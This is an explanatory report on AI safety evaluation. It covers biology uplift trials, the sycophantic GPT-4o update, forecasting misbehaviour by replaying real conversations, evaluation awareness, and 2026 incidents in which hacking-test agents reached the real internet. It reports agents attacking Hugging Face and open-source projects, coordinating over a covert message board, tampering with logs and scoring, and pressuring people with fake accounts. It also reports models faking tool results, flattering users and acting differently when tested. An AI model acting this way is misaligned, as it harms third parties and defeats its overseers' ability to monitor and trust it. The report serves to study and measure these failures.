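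Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, and they take this as evidence that the safeguards hardly work. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the figure counts people who didn't mention a problem, and many of the participants' questions may not have been ones a safeguard should block.

### Why the two trials disagree

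Both studies were scenario evaluations using models from mid-2025, so a difference in the models can't explain much of the gap. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, recommends reading them together. The most obvious difference is that one study required hands-on work. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

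The laboratory tasks also required persistence, since they took weeks and often needed several attempts, while a model can answer a benchmark question in minutes. Twenty-five of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures. A person determined to cause harm might keep going for longer than eight weeks.

People also had trouble using the models well. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, although the models could have given feedback on one. Yet participants who used AI more were no more likely to grow cells successfully. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often scored higher alone than when a novice used them, much as chatbots did in the medical study with volunteers.

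Bad advice was a further cause, and it is easy to mistake for a lack of hands-on skill. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, describes how SecureBio and RAND reanalysed the trial's transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They looked at one task with a planning stage that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as getting the planning right, but only 12 of them completed the task. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used a plan that could work.

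The success rate in the hands-on part was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%, rather than 21%. The other participants might have done worse in that part, since people who found a workable plan were probably more capable in other ways. Still, many participants failed before their manual skill made any difference.

Better advice would prevent some of those failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle poorly written questions much better than older models did. These tests assessed the advice, so they don't show how many more novices would succeed. But they make the 2025 trial a poor guide to Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

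Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak defence. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. But very few people in either group completed all three core tasks.

### The case for testing people, and its cost

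Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that developers should routinely measure how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm. Benchmarks test the model without a user. Red teaming usually stops once the model has produced something harmful, without asking whether anyone could use it or could have found it elsewhere. They propose comparing people alone, AI alone and people with AI, and reporting

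uplift ratio = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI.

For novices on the Virology Capabilities Test, the ratio is 27.7 ÷ 5.1, or about 5.4. The AI-alone condition shows whether people are getting the most out of the model. On one molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25.3% and the models alone scored 49.2%, so users had a lot of room to improve.

The ratio is less useful when success is rare. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a warning that the model has made something newly possible. But a small control group could easily have no successes by chance. If the true success rate is 2%, there is a 22% chance that nobody in a control group of 76 people succeeds.

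Vaccaro and colleagues give more convincing advice on null results. They say researchers should decide in advance what size of effect would matter for safety, such as a fivefold uplift, and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. If researchers find no significant difference, they should then test whether the effect falls within limits set beforehand.

By that standard the Active Site trial was large enough, and its upper limit of 2.62 rules out a fivefold uplift for those models and those novices, but not a doubling. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% with the same reliability would take roughly 1,050 people, about seven times as many as took part. Whether the trial is reassuring therefore depends on how large an increase society will tolerate, which can't be determined statistically.

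Trials are also slow. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes for METR that it took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and the results appeared six months after it ended. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

Righetti thinks cost is a smaller problem than finding skilled staff, since one leading biology benchmark cost an estimated $0.4 million and another $2.9 million. The proposal is to run trials about twice a year, separately from product releases, and use them to check what benchmark scores mean. This works only if a company can tighten safeguards after release, so a worrying result six months later would come too late for a model whose weights anyone can already download.

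Vaccaro and colleagues accept that nobody can repeat a full trial for every model. They suggest using past trials to build a statistical formula that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, with new trials as spot checks. The idea is sensible, but there is little data to build the formula from. Of the nine earlier evaluations they list, four give no numerical result and only one published its data. In the two 2026 studies, models of the same generation also produced a ratio of about 3.5 on computer tasks and 0.79 in a laboratory, so researchers would have to fit a separate formula to each kind of work.

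Even a perfect trial would use a stand-in for the real task. Participants in the Active Site trial received a laboratory and materials and were tested on each skill separately, so the results can't be used to estimate anyone's chance of completing a whole project. The participants were also beginners, and Righetti warns that measuring how far AI helps teams of experts will be much harder.

### What monitoring can show

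Companies can watch for attempts at misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons but also has legitimate purposes. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

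Such records show that people are using commercial models for sensitive research, and they sometimes show how a safeguard performed. In one case, the filters on stronger models left a researcher with only weaker ones. Anthropic judged that the weaker models gave limited and mostly clerical help, but it had no comparison group for this estimate of uplift.

Monitoring can't give a rate of misuse because, as with the police cameras in Essex, the log doesn't contain the cases that nobody noticed. Anthropic points out that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated user, so monitoring probably misses more capable users more often. In one case, the people Anthropic had banned were back within days. Other banned users may have gone to a competitor. None of the five cases involved Anthropic's most capable models.

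Outsiders also depend on companies to look for misuse and publish what they find. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, emphasises that no law required Anthropic to act as it did.

### Incident records and expert estimates

A confirmed attack in which AI had played an important part would prove that such misuse is possible, but we can learn very little from the absence of one. If the chance of a major human-caused outbreak were 0.3% a year, there would be a 97% chance of going ten years without one. If AI doubled the annual risk, that chance would still be 94%. Even after an outbreak, investigators might not be able to tell whether it was deliberate or whether AI had helped.

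The 0.3% is an expert estimate. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the Active Site trial and to estimate the probability of an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Outbreaks caused by laboratory accidents counted. Thirty of the 77 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The table gives median predictions for the share of novices who would complete the core tasks.

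| Group | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists' predictions were furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because experts forget how hard the basics are. But the ratio between their two predictions was the closest to the ratio in the trial. Seventeen virologists are too few to conclude much about which group to ask.

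Expert estimates can connect a trial's result to the risk of an outbreak, which no experiment can do. After learning the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of this risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a future trial found a fivefold uplift, with success rising from 5% to 25%, they would put the risk at 0.7%. Nobody can check these estimates with a trial, as was done for the predictions in the table. The middle half of the original estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed after forecasters saw the result and one another's answers, but closer agreement doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

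Developers therefore have to choose safeguards before they know how dangerous a model is. Anthropic says its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give sophisticated users meaningful help with dangerous research, but that it can't say the same of recent ones. It has restricted a wide range of biological questions on models such as Claude Fable 5, and favours giving fuller access to users it has vetted. Righetti also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because they take months to develop. Such caution hinders legitimate scientists, and although a company can estimate how many of their questions it refuses, it can't count the attacks it prevents.

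## What developers learn from real conversations

Researchers can't safely test biological misuse on real users, but most conversations with a chatbot are harmless, and developers have records of many of them. These records are the closest thing AI safety has to an operational evaluation. But trying a model on real users can mislead a developer that measures the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well when tried on users, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

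### An update that users liked

The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it tried to please people even when this was bad for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on stored prompts, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing ratings and usage between a small number of users who tried the new version and other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who try each model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk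 for some time. The company released the new version on the strength of the evaluation and A/B results, despite the testers' unease.

The A/B test had real users and a real product, so by the biometric definitions it was close to an operational evaluation. Its weakness was that it judged the update by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal OpenAI had added to the update's training. A model trained to win users' approval will tend to score well on such a test. NIST's insistence on unseen data guards against a similar problem.

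OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Until then, the safety tests that could stop a release had mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI said it would now also treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad "personality" as reasons to stop a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and let some volunteers try certain models early. These changes would probably have helped with GPT-4o, but sycophancy tests don't detect other problems, so OpenAI also needed a way to discover those that nobody had thought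 to test for.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In December 2025, three OpenAI researchers published a blog post on tests built from production traffic, the requests that users send to a deployed model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues developed these tests into a way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave.

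The researchers start with a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations. Software removes account details and other identifying information, and the sample includes only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Another AI model then grades the replies for each known kind, and the share it flags is the forecast of how often that kind will occur after release. If OpenAI releases the new model, the same grader checks a sample of its real conversations, so the researchers can compare the forecast with what happened.

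In biometric terms, the replay is a technology evaluation, like NPL's test on recorded street video, and the count after release is an operational evaluation.

The sample leaves out business customers, software developers who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface, conversations with attached files, and "temporary" chats. People may well choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive, so the missing conversations could differ from the rest in ways that matter for safety.

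### Hard prompts and real traffic

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with OpenAI's usual safety tests, which use difficult prompts from conversations where earlier models misbehaved. The table gives results for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. The last two columns are rates per 100,000 replies.

| Unsafe content | Failures on hard prompts | Forecast from replay | Rate after release |
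|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Non-violent crime | 0.0% | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The failure rate on hard prompts was about 60 times the rate in real use for sexual content and more than 1,200 times for violence, so no single factor would convert one rate into the other. For non-violent crime and extremism, the model had no failures on the hard prompts but did fail in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on its hard prompts do not represent average traffic.

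Developers might still use hard prompts to predict whether a problem will get better or worse with the next model, but replays did this more accurately. Across three releases, the real rate of some kind of unsafe content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the hard prompts in seven. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism, where every model scored zero, so the test couldn't predict a direction. In the other ten cases, the replays were right nine times and the hard prompts seven, a much smaller advantage.

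### How accurate the forecasts were

The typical forecast was fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

However, many rates hardly change from one model to the next, and these can be forecast by assuming that the new model will behave like the old one. For GPT-5.4, the replays were closer than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories and no better overall. Among the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays were closer in eight. This comparison slightly favors the replays, because the assumption is by definition wrong by at least that factor in all 11 categories, and a developer can't know in advance which categories will change that much.

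Some of the most informative results are for misleading or manipulative behaviour. All the rates below are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning indicates is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
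| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast is impressive because the rate tripled and the replays predicted it to within 5%. But in the last three rows, the replays predicted an improvement and the problem got worse. Calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had run a search, was 21 times as common as forecast. The error for emotional dependence is smaller but perhaps more worrying, because emotional dependence is close to the kind of harm that led OpenAI to withdraw the GPT-4o update.

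To find the cause of the errors, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to replay conversations it had already had with users. The model and the users were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the replay, for example from tools that did not work as they do in ChatGPT. These flaws in the replay accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can fix a bad replay more easily than they can predict what users will ask in the future.

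The forecasts were not quite made in advance. The researchers registered a set before the release, then improved their software and registered a new set six weeks later. They looked at the real rates only after that, so the results could not have influenced the new forecasts, but OpenAI could not have used those forecasts to decide on the release. (The researchers also corrected two mistakes after seeing the results, and both corrections made their method look worse.)

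There is less evidence for the automated audit than for the forecasts. Williams and colleagues report that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it, but they already knew about the problem when they ran the audit. Calculator hacking was also the only new kind of misbehaviour they know of in that period, so the audit has had only one chance to find one.

### Replaying the work of agents

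An agent's work is harder to replay than a chat because it may involve hundreds of actions, such as editing files or sending requests over a network. Letting an unreleased model repeat them on live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict, so OpenAI has a second language model imitate the systems' responses.

The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They showed GPT-5.4 pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulating model a copy of the code from the time of the session, records of past responses and read-only access to some services, GPT-5.4 picked the simulated session 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

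OpenAI used a similar simulation before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists simulation among its current methods, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

### How often filters refuse real users

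OpenAI ran Astra's hard-prompt tests on the model alone, without the filters used in the product. Filters also make mistakes, including refusing harmless requests. When Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content, it reported no statistically significant increase in refusals of real traffic from Claude's free and Pro users. Anthropic later acknowledged that the filters had made Claude somewhat more likely to refuse harmless questions. Both statements can be true, because a small increase may not be statistically significant.

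*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, reports that newer filters refuse 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the first version. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the newer filters should wrongly refuse less than 0.05% of requests. Nobody knows what each user intended, so the share of refusals that were mistakes is unknown.

An average can also hide a high refusal rate for a few people. If 1% of requests were about biology and all the refusals fell among them, the overall rate would still be 0.05%, but the filters would refuse 5% of biology questions, which a biologist would notice.

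A test set of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones would probably greatly overstate how often ordinary users are refused, because it leaves out the requests for recipes and emails that no filter would block. But it would be better for comparing two filters, since at a refusal rate of 0.05%, a tester would see only about one refusal in every 2,000 ordinary requests.

### Models that recognise a test

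Real traffic has another advantage, which has no parallel in the biometric cases. A language model may behave differently if it recognizes or suspects that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition or suspicion evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey presented in 2026, argues that evaluation awareness undermines conclusions drawn from tests unless developers take steps against it. The survey discusses making tests resemble real use as one such step.

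Williams and colleagues measured how well replays do this for GPT-5.2. They asked the model whether each conversation was a test and used other AI models to search its written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test or about how someone might grade or monitor it.

| | Real conversations | Replays | Tests for scheming | SWE-bench coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
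| Mentioned an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 0% |
| Reasoned about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.08% | 61.9% | 29.1% |

The replays were about as likely as real conversations to look like a test. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests were mostly people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

Newer models more often show signs of suspecting that they are being tested. In 96% of cases in a UK government test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested much more often than its predecessor. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, which tested Astra independently, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were therefore not substantial evidence.

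Counting such remarks may understate the problem, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK government results for Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80% of the time but revealed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic has therefore examined models' internal activity too. It judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made those choices better or worse.

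Models sometimes behave better when they suspect a test. In a quick experiment for *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding a sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative.

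OpenAI found the opposite pattern in its own agents. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in real use. All six made the right decision less often in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed a test's purpose wrongly. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one moved its results substantially in opposite directions.

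These findings may be consistent, because peralice's added sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured. If so, a developer can't correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from a test score, since awareness could raise or lower the score depending on what the model infers the tester wants. A replay largely avoids this problem for ordinary chats. For agents, whether it does depends on how realistic the simulated tools are, and a more capable model may detect a simulation that GPT-5.4 does not.

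### Rare harms, imperfect graders and the next message

Random samples contain few serious failures. OpenAI says its replays can't measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000, and even failures above that rate produce few cases. The forecast for extremism corresponds to two or three cases among roughly 200,000 conversations. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. If 500 million people had one conversation each week, that failure would happen about 50 times a week.

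Developers can sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for the oversampling afterwards, which Williams and colleagues suggest for future work. They can also build tests from failures that have already happened. OpenAI did this after incidents led it to pause internal use of a model designed for long tasks. It found that improving the model's results on these tests made its behaviour in production safer. Neither approach helps much with a failure that only a new ability makes possible, because old conversations may contain nothing that triggers it.

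The graders also make mistakes, and comparing forecasts with later results won't necessarily reveal them, because the same grader produces both numbers. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 replies per 100,000, and the grader flags those plus 10 harmless ones, for a reported rate of 20. If the next model misbehaves half as often and the grader still flags 10 harmless replies, the reported rate falls only to 15. A forecast of 15 would match that result exactly, even though the true rate is 5.

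The grader relies partly on the model's written reasoning to detect deception. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. Some of the drop in flags in the coding simulation could therefore reflect misbehaviour that was harder to see.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because only the developers have the conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. The forecasts from public conversations correctly identified which of two models would do better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

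A replay also stops after one reply, because the user wrote the next message in response to the old model, and it can't show how that person would have reacted to the new one. OpenAI found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its forecasts. But those forecasts concern what the model writes, and the medical study with volunteers showed that simulated users can be poor predictors of what people do with an answer.

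This limits what a replay could have revealed about the GPT-4o update. None of the 20 categories is specifically for flattery, although the audit might have detected it, and a grader with the right instructions could have counted flattering replies. Neither the audit nor the grader could have shown whether someone who read such replies every day for a month quit a job or stopped seeing friends. Researchers would have to follow users over time to learn that, as the second Penda trial followed patients for two weeks.

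## Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, each discovered that agents in tests of hacking ability had attacked real people or organisations. In these tests, which are scenario evaluations in biometric terms, the agent works in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, and tries to break into a practice target. The tests usually depend on this isolation to protect real systems. When OpenAI simulates its agents' work, by contrast, a second model imitates the outside systems, so a mistake can't damage a real one.

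All three had run the models without their safety filters to find out the most the models could do. This removed a layer of protection, so the incidents can't be used to estimate how often a public product would cause similar ones.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing whether its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. On 8 July, agents found a way onto the internet and began looking for material about their test on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI reports that the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's working systems between 11 and 13 July, partly with login details that people had exposed online. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out much of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out some of it.

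The agents were supposed to work separately, but OpenAI had given them a shared service for downloading software, and they turned it into a message board. According to METR's figures, cited in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that the agents had a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it and tried to tamper with logs. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, so the logs of such a test are not dependable ground truth.

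The models kept trying to cheat, and OpenAI's own arrangements made it possible. The first messages appeared in May, when agents in training received tasks that depended on files they couldn't reach. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the shared service. It took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents regained internet access the next day, but OpenAI did not notice until 19 July.

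The model is hard to separate completely from the pipeline here. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board existed. An unnoticed fault in the training environment may therefore have become part of the model's behaviour.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic's incidents began with a wrong setting. An outside company, Irregular, had built the exercises, and Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access when it did. Anthropic also did not specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack. Anthropic describes four incidents involving four models and seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

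Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model decided that it was on a copy of the entire internet, and stopped when it realised this was wrong. Stopping may have been luck, since the model usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran it from similar points. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

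Anthropic considers the Claude Mythos 5 incident the worst. The model published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that this was a simulation. In July Anthropic largely accepted such statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September Anthropic had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue.

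The best evidence for this is a comparison in which Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the task that had led up to them. The copies were much more likely to judge that the evidence came from a real system than the model had been during the task. The model could therefore interpret the evidence, but did so less well when the answer might have required it to stop. When Anthropic re-ran the incident with clearer evidence that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same until the evidence was unambiguous.

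These failures were rare among Anthropic's tests. Anthropic reported in July that its first search covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and that six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, belonged to the three incidents it found. Someone who read 100 of the runs at random would have had about a 0.4% chance of seeing an attack. Yet when Anthropic recreated the kind of exercise that had gone wrong, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The low overall rate probably reflects how seldom those conditions occurred more than how the model behaves in them.

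Anthropic also checked whether its product safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it studied closely. The filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it concluded from that reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

### An internet connection left open on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models. AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

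In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the agent also used a fake account to try to discredit a student who had warned that the code was malicious. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

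AISI's test setup contributed to the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise appear to have no permitted solution. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and the test had no live monitoring. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour started, and stopped everything within an hour. But faulty prompts can't explain all of the behaviour, because some agents did the same when they had the instructions they needed.

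Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. These rates are therefore less certain than rates from the same number of independent runs would be.

### Telling the model that its target was real

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's follow-up experiment, which started from the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. During long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another AI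 model imitating the outside world.

With four such statements, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when asked whether the attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 statements. Only 25 runs used all 16, so the true rate of continuing could be as low as about 89%. When the researchers also added a section ordering the model not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs. An explicit prohibition therefore worked much better than information about the likely harm, though a 12% failure rate is still far too high to rely on.

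This gap between answers and actions matters for safety testing because Mythos 5 would have scored well on a questionnaire about right and wrong. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often attacked after saying that an attack would harm someone. The result depends partly on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

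Mythos 5 gave some poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. It cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in 90% of its answers, although many human programmers keep such a file. It treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the world was artificial in 12%. The researchers catalogued 15 types of invalid reasoning, all of which favoured the conclusion that it was in a simulation.

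### How often newer models do it

Both organisations also tested other models in similar situations. AISI wrote 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic wrote an exercise that models could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. Anthropic also tested models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used files or login details from outside it. Help Net Security reported those results in November.

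| Model | AISI's 100 exercises | Anthropic's recreated exercise | Anthropic's weakened sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | about 80% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | about 30% | not given |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | about 30% | not given |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | not given | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | not given | not given | 3.1% |

Mythos 5 misbehaved far more often than the newer Claude models in all three tests, but the newer models' rates varied widely between tests. Opus 5 misbehaved about 30% of the time in Anthropic's exercise and about 1% of the time in AISI's, perhaps because a model could not succeed in Anthropic's exercise without breaking the rules. Someone trying to predict behaviour in use would make very different decisions depending on which rate they relied on.

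None of these figures is a rate for ordinary work. AISI's exercises began with a summary of failed attempts, so the 60% applies to agents that were already stuck. That may be one reason the 60% is so much higher than the 21% in the original incident, even though the 21% includes lesser actions.

The improvement may also be smaller than it looks, because evaluation awareness can improve behaviour. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's exercises, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of the exercises, but in 89% it correctly stated that the results from its tools were fabricated, so it might not have attacked on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still count its attacks as evidence of misalignment, because the attacks broke the rules of the exercise and Mythos 5 had made the same kind of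 statement when the people were real.

### A practice network with no planted way in

AISI's other main tool is the cyber range, a simulated company network that an agent tries to take over. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute began building its own ranges because single hacking puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defenders' monitoring poorly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company.

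AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. The range has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a weakness for the agent to find. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing.

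Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, but this uncertainty hardly matters because the previous score was zero. The result shows that a model can find its way through a reasonably secure network without human help. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer".

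Tests of separate skills had given a much weaker signal of this jump. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported success rates of 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra on individual network-attack tasks, and 85% and 100% on finding and exploiting weaknesses. Small differences can add up over a long attack. If an attack needed 20 consecutive steps and each worked 85% of the time, the whole attack would succeed only 4% of the time. This exaggerates the effect because real agents can retry a failed step, but it shows why two models with similar scores on parts of a job may differ greatly on the whole job.

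Zero Energy had no security team watching, so an agent that set off an alarm faced no consequences. At a well-run company, someone might have disconnected it. Irregular's results suggest that this omission is important. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, so the range did not test the skill in which the newer model had barely improved. The range's results probably apply better to companies with nobody on duty at night than to those with full-time defenders.

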